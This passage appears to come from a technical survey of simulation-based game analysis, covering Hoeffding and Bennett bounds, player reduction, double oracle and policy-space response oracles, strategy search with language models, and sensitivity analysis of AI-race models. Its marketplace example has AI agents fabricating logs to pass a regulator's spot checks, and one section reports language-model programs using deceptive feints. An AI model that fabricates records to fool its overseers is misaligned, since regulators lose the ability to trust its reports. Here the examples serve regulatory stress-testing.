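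*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) shows that if every estimated payoff is within e of its true value, so are the estimates of the average payoff at any profile and the payoff of the worst-off agent. In the race, the table gives nearly the right payoff for mutual safety. The problem is that the teams wouldn't stay there.

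### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true value. If payoffs lie within a range of width c, the average of m independent runs misses by more than e with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2me²/c²). For a table with K payoffs, the probability that at least one of them misses is at most K times as large. (This step is the union bound, which simply adds up the probabilities.) Setting the total to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for m gives the number of runs needed for each profile:

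m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2e²)

With a payoff range of 1, an error of 0.05, 1,000 payoffs and 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is ln(40,000), or about 10.6. Dividing by 0.005 gives about 2,120 runs per profile. This guarantees a regret of at most 0.1, a tenth of the payoff range. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, about 8,480. Adding more payoffs to the table adds little to the runs per profile, and a million payoffs would need only about 3,500. However, the total number of runs still grows because each extra profile needs its own runs.

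In the race at a risk of 0.65, a single run gives a lone unsafe team a payoff of either 15 or 0. The true regret of mutual safety is 0.25, so an analyst can be sure of ruling it out only if the error is below 0.0625. With four payoffs to estimate, that takes about 146,000 runs per profile. A computer can do this in moments for such a simple model, but Wellman and colleagues mention a supply chain simulation that took seven hours of processor time per run. At that rate, even 2,120 runs of a single profile would take 1.7 years of processor time.

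Hoeffding's inequality assumes that payoffs vary as much as their range allows. Bennett's inequality uses the actual variance v, and a sufficient number of runs is then

m = 2 ln(2K/δ) × (c/(3e) + v/e²)

If no payoff in the example above has a standard deviation of more than 0.1, v is 0.01 and about 226 runs are enough instead of 2,120. Analysts rarely know the variance in advance, but *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) gives a version that estimates it from the same runs. Correcting for luck can also reduce the number of runs needed. In the supply chain simulation, researchers adjusted the payoffs for the level of customer demand in each run, which cut the amount of simulation they needed by up to half.

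Both inequalities give worst-case bounds, and actual errors are often far smaller. Wellman and colleagues give an example with an auction game small enough to solve exactly. After 20 runs per profile, Bennett's inequality guaranteed the payoffs only to within 5.63, which limits the regret of the estimated equilibrium to about 11.3, but its true regret was 0.01.

They also estimated the regret by bootstrapping, which doesn't require knowing the true game. For each profile, they drew 20 payoffs at random from the 20 on record, allowing repeats, then rebuilt the table and recalculated the regret. Over 50 repetitions, the regret averaged 0.24 and was below about 0.72 in 95 percent of them. In earlier tests, such estimates often matched the true regret well. The bootstrap estimates are more useful than a limit of 11.3, but unlike the inequalities, they carry no guarantee.

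### Tables too large to fill

When agents are interchangeable, a profile is defined by how many of them play each strategy. With n agents and k strategies, the number of profiles is (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!). For 25 firms with five strategies, there are 23,751 profiles. If payoffs span a range of 1, estimating all of them to within 0.05 would take about 72 million runs. With ten strategies, the number of profiles rises to 52,451,256.

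Checking a single candidate equilibrium takes far fewer profiles. If all 25 firms play the same strategy out of five, an analyst needs to simulate only that profile and the four in which one firm switches to another strategy. If the firms randomise between two strategies, 101 profiles are enough. An analyst can therefore confirm one equilibrium while most of the table is empty, but can't rule out others in the empty part.

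Player reduction replaces the full table with one for fewer players. In the older, hierarchical version, each of five players decides for a group of five firms. This cuts the 23,751 profiles to 126, but firms can then change strategy only in groups.

In a race, this can reverse the advice. Suppose 25 teams compete for a prize of 10 per round, with a speed of 1.5 and a risk of 0.9. If all are safe, each earns 0.4. A single team that becomes unsafe earns 1.5 on average, because it wins the whole prize when it avoids a setback, so mutual safety is not an equilibrium. Five teams that become unsafe together share the prize and earn only 0.3 each on average. The reduced table would therefore wrongly show mutual safety as an equilibrium, and a regulator might organise a one-off switch to safety when only a standing penalty would work.

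*Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012) proposed a method that avoids this. Each of the five players controls one firm and treats each of the other four players as six of the remaining 24 firms. Suppose two players choose strategy A, one chooses B and two choose C. A player who chose A faces one A, one B and two Cs, which stand for 6, 6 and 12 firms. With its own firm added, its payoff comes from a simulation with 7 firms playing A, 6 playing B and 12 playing C. The payoff for B comes from a different simulation, with 12 firms playing A, 1 playing B and 12 playing C. The table still has 126 profiles, but filling it requires simulating 350 full-size profiles.

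In the race, this method compares 0.4 with 1.5 and correctly rejects mutual safety. Wiedenbeck and Wellman prove that it always finds exactly the right equilibria among profiles in which every agent plays the same single strategy.

A reduced game, with five players standing in for 25 firms, can give the wrong answer when agents randomise. Suppose each firm plays A or B with equal probability and earns 0.1 either way. A third strategy, C, earns 1 if six or fewer of the other 24 firms play A, and nothing otherwise. In the full game this happens about 1 percent of the time, so C isn't worth playing. In the reduced game C earns 1 whenever at most one of the four other players chooses A, which happens 31 percent of the time. The reduced table would therefore show a large gain from switching to C and reject an equilibrium of the full game. Wright points out the opposite error, accepting a false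 equilibrium because the table omits the profiles that would show a profitable deviation.

Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested their method on games with 12 agents and six strategies, which were small enough to solve in full. They compared the strategies agents used in equilibria of the reduced and full games. In congestion games, where agents choose among shared facilities that become less valuable as more agents use them, the four-player reduced games differed from the full games by an average of 0.10 strategies with their method and 1.05 with the hierarchical method. In games where agents extend credit to each other, the averages were 1.60 and 3.72, so even the better method was often wrong about which strategies agents would use.

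Researchers can also predict the missing payoffs. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, trained a neural network to predict what each strategy earns against any mix of the others. They then ran more simulations near the predicted equilibria and retrained the network, repeating this ten times. The method can handle games with 100 players, and it found better approximate equilibria than earlier methods in the harder games they tested.

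The 2e limit applies to such predictions only if something limits their error in the profiles that nobody simulated. Even simple interpolation can be wrong by enough to matter. In the three-bidder auctions, Wellman and colleagues interpolated a payoff of 47.85 for offering 40 percent when the others offer 30, but simulation gave 50.48. The equilibrium payoff is 51.5, so an error of the same size in the other direction would have made switching to 40 percent look profitable.

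### Stopping early where the answer is clear

Running every profile equally often wastes runs on profiles that can't affect the result. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald tested a method that samples in rounds, doubling the number of runs each time. After each round, it drops any strategy that, in the data so far, earns clearly less than some other strategy whatever the other agents do. The table compares this method's total number of runs with the number equal sampling would need for an error of 0.125. Payoffs range from −10 to 10 before noise, and both methods use Hoeffding's inequality.

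| Two-player game | Change in total runs |
|---|---|
| Congestion game, 5 facilities | 46% fewer |
| One player's gain is the other's loss, 30 strategies | 40% fewer |
| Congestion game, 3 facilities | 27% more |
| Congestion game, 2 facilities | More than twice as many |

If nothing is dropped, the four rounds together take 3.75 times as many runs as equal sampling, and little can be dropped in small games. The comparison is slightly unfair to the new method because it ended with errors of 0.08 or 0.09 instead of 0.125.

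Cousins and colleagues instead stop sampling a profile once its payoffs are accurate enough, using a separate variance for each payoff. How much sampling this avoids depends heavily on how the variance is spread across the table. Since no payoff is left with a large error, the 2e limit still holds for the whole table.

Methods that drop profiles for having high regret leave those profiles with the rough payoffs they had when sampling stopped. In *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022) found a counterexample to part of the guarantee published in 2020 for one such method. The original guarantee holds for exact equilibria of the estimated game but can fail for approximate ones, and some games have no exact equilibrium in which each player uses a single strategy. Their corrected pruning rules restore the guarantee. Using these rules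 with the stopping rule of Cousins and colleagues took up to 50 percent fewer simulation runs than using the stopping rule alone, for equilibria of similar quality.

### Strategies outside the table

All these guarantees apply only to strategies in the strategy set. The proof of the 2e limit starts from the estimated payoff of a switch, and a strategy that nobody simulated has no estimated payoff. Switching to such a strategy could raise an agent's payoff by any amount, however small e is.

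The race experiment described earlier shows how large the gap can be. At a risk cap of 60 percent, mutual safety is an equilibrium among the three original strategies, so its regret is zero. The payoffs are calculated directly from the rules, so e is also zero. Adding the strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its rival raises the regret of mutual safety in a nine-round race to at least 44 points, about three-quarters of what a safe company earns.

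Adding strategies doesn't always reduce the regret. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two agents and four strategies, numbered 1 to 4. If both agents choose the same strategy, each earns its number. Strategy 4 also earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2 and 8 against strategy 3. An analyst who starts with strategy 1 and adds the others in order will predict at each step that both agents play the newest strategy, which has zero regret in the analyst's own table. In the full game, the regret is 3 at first, then 4, then 5, and falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added.

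An analyst can test an equilibrium by searching for a better strategy outside the payoff table. Wright did this for a simulated stock market with 25 traders and a market maker, a dealer who always offers to buy and sell. The traders in the original study followed simple rules, and a coin toss decided whether each would buy or sell on arrival. Wright trained learning programs to trade against the estimated equilibria. When the programs had to follow the coin toss, their payoffs levelled off at or near those of the equilibrium traders, which suggests that the regret was small. When they could choose whether to buy or sell, they earned more. The equilibria therefore seem reliable for traders bound by the coin toss, but less so for traders who can choose, as real traders can.

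## Searching for the missing strategies

Leaving one strategy out of a simulation can reverse a policy ranking even when every payoff is exact. Suppose companies run AI agents that trade on a shared marketplace, and each agent must report its own errors to a regulator. Under rule A, the regulator spot-checks the reports against logs that the agents keep. Under rule B, an outside auditor keeps the logs, which lowers each agent's payoff by 0.5. The table gives the payoff to an agent that uses the strategy in the row.

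| | A: other is honest | A: other is mildly evasive | A: other fabricates | B: other is honest | B: other is mildly evasive | B: other fabricates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Mildly evasive** | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Fabricating** | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

An analyst who considers only honest agents and mildly evasive ones, which leave out small errors, will find that honesty gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Honest play is therefore the only equilibrium under both rules. Each agent's payoff is then 4 under rule A and 3.5 under rule B, so the analyst recommends A.

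A fabricating agent invents its logs. Under rule A, these logs pass the spot checks, and fabrication earns the most against every opponent. In the only equilibrium, everyone fabricates and earns 1. Under rule B, fabrication earns less than honesty against every opponent, so the agents stay honest and still earn 3.5. Rule B now ranks first by 2.5.

The regret of honest play under rule A is only 1, but each agent's payoff falls by 3 once everyone has switched.

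A profitable new strategy doesn't always change the advice, either. If an honest agent earned 3 instead of 0 against a fabricating one, copying would make two-thirds of the population honest. The average payoff would be 3.67, and rule A would still rank first. An analyst who finds a new strategy therefore has to add it to the table and solve the game again.

### Double oracle

The double oracle algorithm, which dates from 2003, alternates between searching and solving. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, survey this algorithm and its successors. It works as follows:

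1. Start with a short list of strategies for each agent.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists.
3. For each agent, find the best response to that equilibrium among all possible strategies, including those not on the list.
4. If a best response earns more than the equilibrium strategy, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Under rule A, the search starts from honest play, finds fabrication, adds it, and stops at the equilibrium where everyone fabricates. Under rule B, it stops in the first round because no strategy earns more than honest play.

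A longer example uses a game from *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020). Two players each request a whole amount of money from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who requests exactly 1 less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The table shows what double oracle does if the list starts with only 20 and each round uses the equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy or mix.

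| Round | Requests on the list | Best response | What it would earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 19 |
| 2 | 19, 20 | 18 | 37 | 17 |
| 3 | 18 to 20 | 17 | 34 | 14 |
| 4 | 17 to 20 | 16 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 to 20 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 to 20 | Nothing better | 20 | 0 |

The search ends without adding 11, 12, 13 or 14. The equilibrium payoff is 20 in every round, so the estimate of average earnings is correct from the start, but the average request starts too high, at 20, and falls to 16.75.

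In a game with finitely many strategies, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium of the full game, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy first. That can be impossible even for simple games. Omidshafiei and colleagues cite an estimate that tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ deterministic strategies that differ in behaviour.

### Learning the best response

For most simulations, nobody can compute an exact best response. Policy-space response oracles, a framework from 2017, keep the loop but use a learning program, usually a neural network trained by trial and error, to look for the best response. The framework takes the payoffs from simulation, as in any empirical game, and the program can train against a target other than the equilibrium of the current list.

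The choice of target determines which strategies the search finds. In self-play, each new strategy responds only to the newest one. In the money game, requests would fall from 20 to 11 and then return to 20, the best response to 11, so the search would cycle forever. In fictitious play, each new strategy responds to an equal mix of all the earlier responses. In double oracle, each new strategy responds to the equilibrium.

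Responding to the equilibrium can lead to what Bighashdel and colleagues call overfitting. Early equilibria include very few strategies, and a program trained against one of these equilibria may learn tricks that work against nothing else. In games with several equilibria, the search may also explore only strategies near one of them. In a race between AI developers, for example, a search that began with nearly all developers acting safely might never try the strategies that matter once most are acting unsafely.

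Regularised targets reduce overfitting by keeping some weight on other strategies. One method runs a version of the replicator equation in which no strategy's share can fall below a set minimum. Another stops the run early, once the regret within the current list is low enough. In both cases the new strategy has to do reasonably well against a wider range of opponents.

Other methods change the learning program's objective. Some reward it for finding strategies that differ from those already on the list, either in what they do or in how their payoffs vary across opponents. This can uncover strategies that a search based on payoff alone would miss, but they are not necessarily useful. Bighashdel and colleagues report a 2023 finding that the usual measures of diversity had no clear connection to how close the search came to an equilibrium.

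They also describe experiments in which changing the learning program's objective steered the search towards outcomes with higher total welfare. This is useful for designing cooperative agents, but it could make a policy forecast misleading, because a program rewarded for everyone's welfare is less likely to find a strategy such as fabrication, which a self-interested company might adopt.

### Comparing search methods

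Strategy exploration is the systematic search for strategies to add to an empirical game so that it represents the full game well with as few additions as possible. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman studied this problem in *Strategy Exploration in Empirical Games* (2010). Two of them had earlier found situations where adding the best response to the equilibrium performs poorly. The 2010 paper proposed looking instead for the strategy that gains most against a set of strategies that rational agents would have no reason to leave.

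Testing which method searches best is difficult. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) found that researchers often judged each method by the regret of its own target, using the equilibrium for double oracle and the average for fictitious play.

They show the problem in a three-strategy game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 2 points and strategy 1 by 0.1, and strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 3. Both searches start with strategy 1. The regrets below are per player in the full game.

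| Round | Double oracle: strategies found | Regret of its equilibrium | Fictitious play: strategies found | Regret of its average | Regret of its equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 3 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.03 | 0 |

In round 2, both methods have found the same strategies, yet fictitious play appears to be ahead because its regret is 1.5 and the other method's is 2. In round 3, its regret falls although it has found no new strategies. In round 4, its list contains the equilibrium of the full game, in which both players use strategy 2, but the regret of its average is still above 1. Comparing the methods by the equilibrium on each one's list removes these contradictions.

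Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the same measure for every method. They prefer one that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2010, which is the lowest full-game regret of any profile that the strategies on the list can form. If the list consists of strategies 1 and 3, the lowest-regret profile has each player choose strategy 3 about 59 percent of the time, and its regret is 1.22. This measure never rises as the list grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the list contains an equilibrium of the full game.

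It also takes a lot of computation, because every regret requires finding a best response from the full game. They suggest instead trying several ways of picking a profile, then applying the one that gives the lowest regrets to all the methods.

This changed a comparison in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. The method with a minimum share for every strategy clearly outperformed double oracle when it was judged by its own target. Wang and colleagues found little difference when they judged both methods by their equilibria. When they judged both by the regularised target, which gave lower regrets, the regularised method did better in later rounds, but by less than in the original comparison.

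Another common shortcut is to pool the strategies that all the methods found and measure regret only against that pool. Wang and colleagues tested this in games where they could also calculate true regret. Profiles with high true regret sometimes looked nearly stable against the pool. In one comparison, fictitious play had higher regret than its rivals in the full game but lower against the pool, so the shortcut ranked the methods in the wrong order.

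Policy comparisons can go wrong in the same way. If an analyst searches longer under rule B than under rule A, rule A may look better only because nobody has found the strategy that defeats it. Giving both searches equal computing time helps but does not guarantee that they are equally thorough, since strategies may be harder to learn under one rule than the other. Analysts can also test every strategy they find under both rules, which takes little extra work.

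### Testing a published equilibrium

Wright took the stock-market equilibria mentioned in the previous section from a published study of how a market maker affects other traders. That study included 13 strategies for traders and up to seven for the market maker.

Wright replaced one of the 25 traders with a learning program and kept everyone else's strategy fixed. The program's inputs were the profit available from buying or selling immediately and the time remaining. Wright divided the combinations of these inputs into 324 situations. In each situation, the program could place an order at one of five profit margins or place no order. It trained for up to 100,000 simulated trading sessions.

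The table shows average payoffs in three versions of the market. Each learner's result is the best Wright obtained from two standard learning methods, and the margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Average visits per trader | Equilibrium trader | Learner bound by a coin toss | Learner free to buy or sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 117.9 |
| 2 | 231.9 | 242.2 ± 13 | 385.1 |
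| 5 | 426.7 | 422.7 ± 21 | 561.2 |

A coin toss tells traders whether to buy or sell. No learner that had to follow it earned significantly more or less than the equilibrium traders, but a learner that could choose whether to buy or sell earned between 32 and 85 percent more. The gain was largest where traders visited the market least often, since a trader with a single visit can usually make a good trade on only one side.

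Wright also checked that the learner could find improvements where they were likely to exist. With the coin toss in force, it earned 9 to 20 percent more than traders using arbitrary mixes of strategies that nobody had presented as equilibria. This makes its failure to beat the equilibria more informative, but doesn't show that it would have detected much smaller gains.

Noise also limits the precision. In the market with the fewest visits, one learned strategy had an average payoff of about 61, but individual sessions ranged from about −17,000 to 24,000. Even after 100,000 sessions, the confidence interval ran from 53.5 to 69.7. Some learned strategies seemed to beat the equilibrium at first because they had been picked as the best of many noisy results, but the advantage disappeared when Wright simulated them again.

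The successful deviations by free traders don't show that the original study was wrong about market makers. To learn whether the market maker's effect would change if traders could choose sides, someone would have to add the new strategies and solve the game again with and without a market maker.

### Why a failed search proves little

If a learner finds a strategy that earns more than the equilibrium strategy, the regret is at least the difference. Some other strategy might earn still more. A search therefore gives only a lower bound on regret:

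regret ≥ payoff of the best strategy found − payoff of the equilibrium strategy

If the search finds no better strategy, the bound is zero, which already held before the search began. Bighashdel and colleagues quote a suitably modest reading of such a result: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium).

Wright's experiments include a clear case of a search missing a better strategy. Besides the two standard learning methods, Wright tried a more elaborate one that plans ahead by simulating possible futures. When it could choose freely whether to buy or sell, its gains were statistically significant in only one of the three markets. In the other two, the simpler methods found gains of 32 and 66 percent. If Wright had used only the elaborate method, the equilibria in those two markets would have appeared to pass the test.

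A failed search should reassure an analyst more when the search was likely to find a profitable missing strategy if one existed. Suppose there is an even chance that one exists. If the learner would find it 80 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the chance to 17 percent. If the learner would find it only 30 percent of the time, the chance is still 41 percent. Repeating the search with the same learner adds little evidence if the learner can't represent the missing strategy. Wright's learner, for instance, did not use the history of earlier orders, so no amount of training would have produced a strategy that relied on it.

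An analyst can estimate the search's success rate by removing a strong known strategy from the list and checking whether the search rediscovers it or finds something as good. This works best when the removed strategy resembles behaviour that would worry a regulator, because a learner that can rediscover a slightly better profit margin may still be unable to discover fabrication.

### Analysing half the strategies

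When a full search would take too much computation, researchers can sample strategies and check how much the results depend on the sample. Omidshafiei and colleagues sampled strategies for several board games by running search programs at different strengths and with different random numbers, and by making some of them try to lose. They then tested how sensitive their results were to the choice of strategies.

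Their two analyses of Go suggest how large the effect can be. Seven versions of the program AlphaGo formed a clear ranking from weakest to strongest. In the sample that included weak and deliberately losing strategies, many strategies beat one another in cycles. The comparison isn't exact, because the sample came from Go on a three-by-three board. But the AlphaGo programs were all built to win, so they would be a poor guide to everything that can happen in the game.

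A simple stability test repeats the analysis with random halves of the strategies. Suppose the marketplace list has 20 strategies, and a single fabricating strategy among them overturns rule A. A random half would leave it out 50 percent of the time, so each rule would rank first in about half of the repeats. With two fabricating strategies that each had the same effect, a random half would leave out both only 24 percent of the time, and rule B would rank first in the other 76 percent.

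If the halves disagree, the ranking depends on a few strategies, and comparing the halves shows which ones. The ranking from the full list may still be right, since one realistic loophole is enough to make a rule fail. Agreement among the halves is weaker evidence, because a strategy that nobody thought of is missing from all of them. If nobody had thought of fabrication, for example, every half would put rule A first.

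### Strategies written by language models

Language models can also supply strategies by writing them as computer programs. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learning program in the usual loop with a language model. In each round, the model receives the rules of the game and the opponents' code, or a summary of it, and writes a program meant to beat the current equilibrium. Simulation then measures how well the program does.

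They compared several versions of the search. In one, the model's first draft joined the list directly. In another, the model revised a losing program up to ten times. A third used AlphaEvolve, which keeps many programs at once and uses a language model to modify them, favouring the ones that score well.

One test was rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 throws. After 20 rounds of search, Hennes and colleagues played the resulting mix of strategies against 43 programs that people had written for competitions. The table gives the average points per match and the average loss to whichever program exploited the mix most.

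| How the search found its strategies | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Language model, up to ten revisions with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model, first draft | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Throwing at random is an equilibrium of this game and does not lose on average to any opponent, so the worst loss is a lower bound on regret. The neural network search left a regret of at least 423 points, which an analyst without the 43 programs might never have noticed. The language models came much closer to an equilibrium. The difference between AlphaEvolve and the version with ten revisions is less certain, because the results varied widely across five repetitions.

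The version with ten revisions had the best average because it exploited weak opponents more. The worst loss is more useful to an analyst looking for missing strategies, because one strong program can still overturn the equilibrium when the average against weak programs is high.

The method may also work better on rock-paper-scissors than it would on a new regulation. Descriptions of good strategies for the game are common in the text that language models learn from, but no such descriptions exist for a new regulation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner raise the same concern about their own experiments, in which language models wrote programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over ten rounds of rewriting and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. In the coin-collecting game, which has fewer well-known solutions,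 they mostly became more complex.

The instructions strongly affected which strategies appeared. Another language model classified the programs and found frequent feints (moves meant mainly to mislead the opponent) only among agents whose instructions allowed deception. Agents told simply to maximise their payoff seldom used them. An analyst who gives every agent the same neutral instruction could therefore miss deceptive strategies that the model behind those agents can write.

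For the marketplace, this suggests requesting programs with several different instructions, such as to comply at the lowest cost, to earn as much as possible, or to pass the spot checks without honest logs. The last instruction targets a suspected loophole, so it is more likely to produce programs that fabricate logs. However, someone must already suspect the loophole to write that instruction, which an open-ended search does not require.

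Programs written as code also help a regulator, who can read how a loophole works and perhaps close it. If requiring secure copies of the logs made fabrication unprofitable and reduced each agent's payoff by 0.2, honest agents would earn 3.8 under the amended rule A, which would again rank above rule B. The analyst would then have to repeat the search, because the amended rule might have a new loophole.

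## Sensitivity analysis of parameters and model structure

Even a model that includes all the right strategies needs numbers for risks, costs and speeds, which researchers often have to guess. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or design choices change. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the output varies in total. Sensitivity analysis divides that variation among the inputs, so researchers can see which numbers to measure more carefully. The standard methods analyze a predicted quantity, such as an average payoff, but policy advice depends on how the policies rank.

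### One input at a time

The simplest design varies one input at a time and holds the others at their baseline values. The results are easy to explain because any change in the output must come from the input that changed. But this design misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together.

Suppose a regulator subsidises a new way of auditing AI systems. Let x₁ be the resulting change in the number of developers that use it, and x₂ how much better or worse it is than the audits it replaces, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The change in safety is

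y = x₁x₂

Both inputs, the change in adoption and the change in audit quality, are zero at the baseline. Safety stays the same if more developers adopt an audit that is no better than the old one, or if the audit improves but no more developers adopt it. An analyst who moves one input at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters, although the change in safety, y, can be anything from −1 to 1 when both move.

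Moving one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. If all the combinations form a cube, moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside it. Saltelli and colleagues point out that this sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25 percent with ten. About a third of the analyses in their review of 280 highly cited papers moved one input at a time. That is adequate for a linear model, in which an input has the same effect everywhere, but only 7 percent of the models were clearly linear.

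In *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016) compared three methods on one model and found that none gave a complete picture. They still recommend starting with an extended one-at-a-time design because it helps uncover the mechanisms behind a result.

### Morris screening

The Morris method also moves one input at a time, but from many random starting points. At each one, it calculates the elementary effect of input i:

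EEᵢ = [ y(with xᵢ raised by Δ) − y ] / Δ

In the audit example, the elementary effect of x₁ equals x₂. Its average is zero because positive and negative effects cancel, but its average absolute value is 0.5. The Morris method therefore reports both averages. It also reports the standard deviation, here 0.58, which shows that the effect of x₁ varies with the starting point.

With ten inputs and 20 starting points, the method needs only 220 runs. It can't measure interactions precisely, so researchers often use it to discard unimportant inputs before an analysis that needs more runs. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), a study of how the body makes blood cells, started with it because the model had many inputs.

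### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output Y among the inputs. Each input has a first-order index S and a total index T:

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ stands for all inputs except Xᵢ. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned the true value of input i. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned the true values of all the other inputs, so it includes input i's interactions with them.

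If both inputs in the audit example are equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, each has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Knowing x₁ alone does not help predict y, because the average of x₂ is zero. If the inputs range from 0 to 1 instead, each has a first-order index of 0.43 and a total index of 0.57. The formula for y is the same in both cases, so the indices depend on the assumed ranges as well as the model.

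Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026), in *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, found strong interactions between parameters in a simulation of foxes hunting bandicoots, which are small marsupials. The energy that bandicoots get from food accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance on its own and 45.9 percent when its interactions with other parameters were included. A linear analysis attributed 0.09 percent of the variance to it.

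The indices take many more runs than Morris screening. With ten inputs and 1,000 random samples, the usual scheme needs 12,000 runs. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the inputs must also be independent of each other, and the output must be a single number. The inputs may not be independent in an AI race, where skipping more precautions probably raises both a team's speed and its risk.

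### Why the ranking needs its own test

An input can cause nearly all the variance in a model's output without affecting the policy advice. In the short race from earlier sections, suppose unsafe teams have a speed of 1.5, the prize per round ranges from 5 to 15, and the risk of a setback ranges from 0.28 to 0.38. Without a safety rule, every team is unsafe and earns 0.75 × prize × (1 − risk). With a rule that costs nothing to enforce, every team earns half the prize. The table breaks down the variance of two outputs by source.

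| Output | Prize alone | Risk alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff without the rule | 97.6% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Gain from the rule | 0.1% | 92.2% | 7.7% |

The prize never changes which policy ranks first, but an analyst who looked only at the payoff would try to measure the prize more precisely. The rule ranks first whenever the risk is above one-third, which is 47 percent of the assumed range. Analysing the gain from the rule correctly identifies the risk as the input that matters. A more direct test is to record which policy ranks first in each run and look for the inputs that change the result.

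The usual analysis can be misleading, as the fox simulation shows. Saves and colleagues found that having more hunting zones made it more likely that both species survived when bandicoots got plenty of energy from food, but less likely when they got little. The advice on hunting therefore depends on how much energy bandicoots get from food, an input that scored 0.09 percent in the linear analysis.

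Epidemic models can differ enormously in their predictions but still rank interventions similarly. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, reran 37 published models of Ebola for a population of 10,000. Without intervention, predictions ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases. Yet reducing transmission at funerals was among the best two of five measures in 29 models, and reducing transmission in the community was among the best two in 33.

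Those results assume that each measure changes the rate it targets by 30 percent, in which case reducing community transmission ranks first in 10 models. If that measure could achieve a 50 percent change while the others stayed at 30 percent, it would rank first in 32 models. The advice was therefore fairly robust to disagreement about the size of the epidemic, but it depended on how effective the measures were assumed to be.

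How policies rank also depends on the objective, which a sweep of the inputs does not vary. Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked modelling teams to compare four plans for reopening workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023). In all 17 models, immediate reopening led to the most infections. When the objective was instead to minimise the days workplaces stayed closed, the ranking reversed.

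### How the assumed range changes the advice

Han and colleagues published the boundaries of the race model's three zones but did not calculate what share of possible races each zone covers. Regulation helps when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe teams, so the zone has a width of 2/(3s). If every risk from 0 to 1 and every speed from 1 to 3 is equally likely, the zone's share is its average width:

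½ ∫₁³ 2/(3s) ds = (ln 3)/3 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives the other shares in the table. The last row uses the range of speeds that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated.

| Speeds considered | Enforcing safety does harm | Regulation helps | Teams choose safety anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 19% | 54% | 27% |
| 1 to 3 | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| 1 to 5 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

An analyst who chose the advice that fits the most cases would recommend regulation for the first range and oppose it for the other two, although the model is the same. The range of risks also matters. If the risk never exceeds 0.5, regulation helps in 62 percent of cases with speeds up to 1.5, but in only 19 percent with speeds up to 3.

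These shares are probabilities only if the ranges reflect real evidence about AI development. Without such evidence, reporting the boundaries is better, because they do not depend on the ranges. A regulator who later learns something about the risk or the speed can apply the boundaries directly.

### Changing the structure

Besides setting parameter values, a modeller decides who interacts with whom, in what order agents act, and how they revise their strategies. An earlier section described how the network affects short races in the race model. Cimpeanu and colleagues found a similar effect in long races, where the original advice was sometimes to encourage risk-taking. They found little need for this encouragement when a few teams had very many connections.

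The order of moves can matter as much. In the two-team race from earlier sections, at a risk of 0.7, each team's best response is to copy the other. Suppose one team starts safe and the other unsafe, and each switches to its best response whenever it can revise its strategy.

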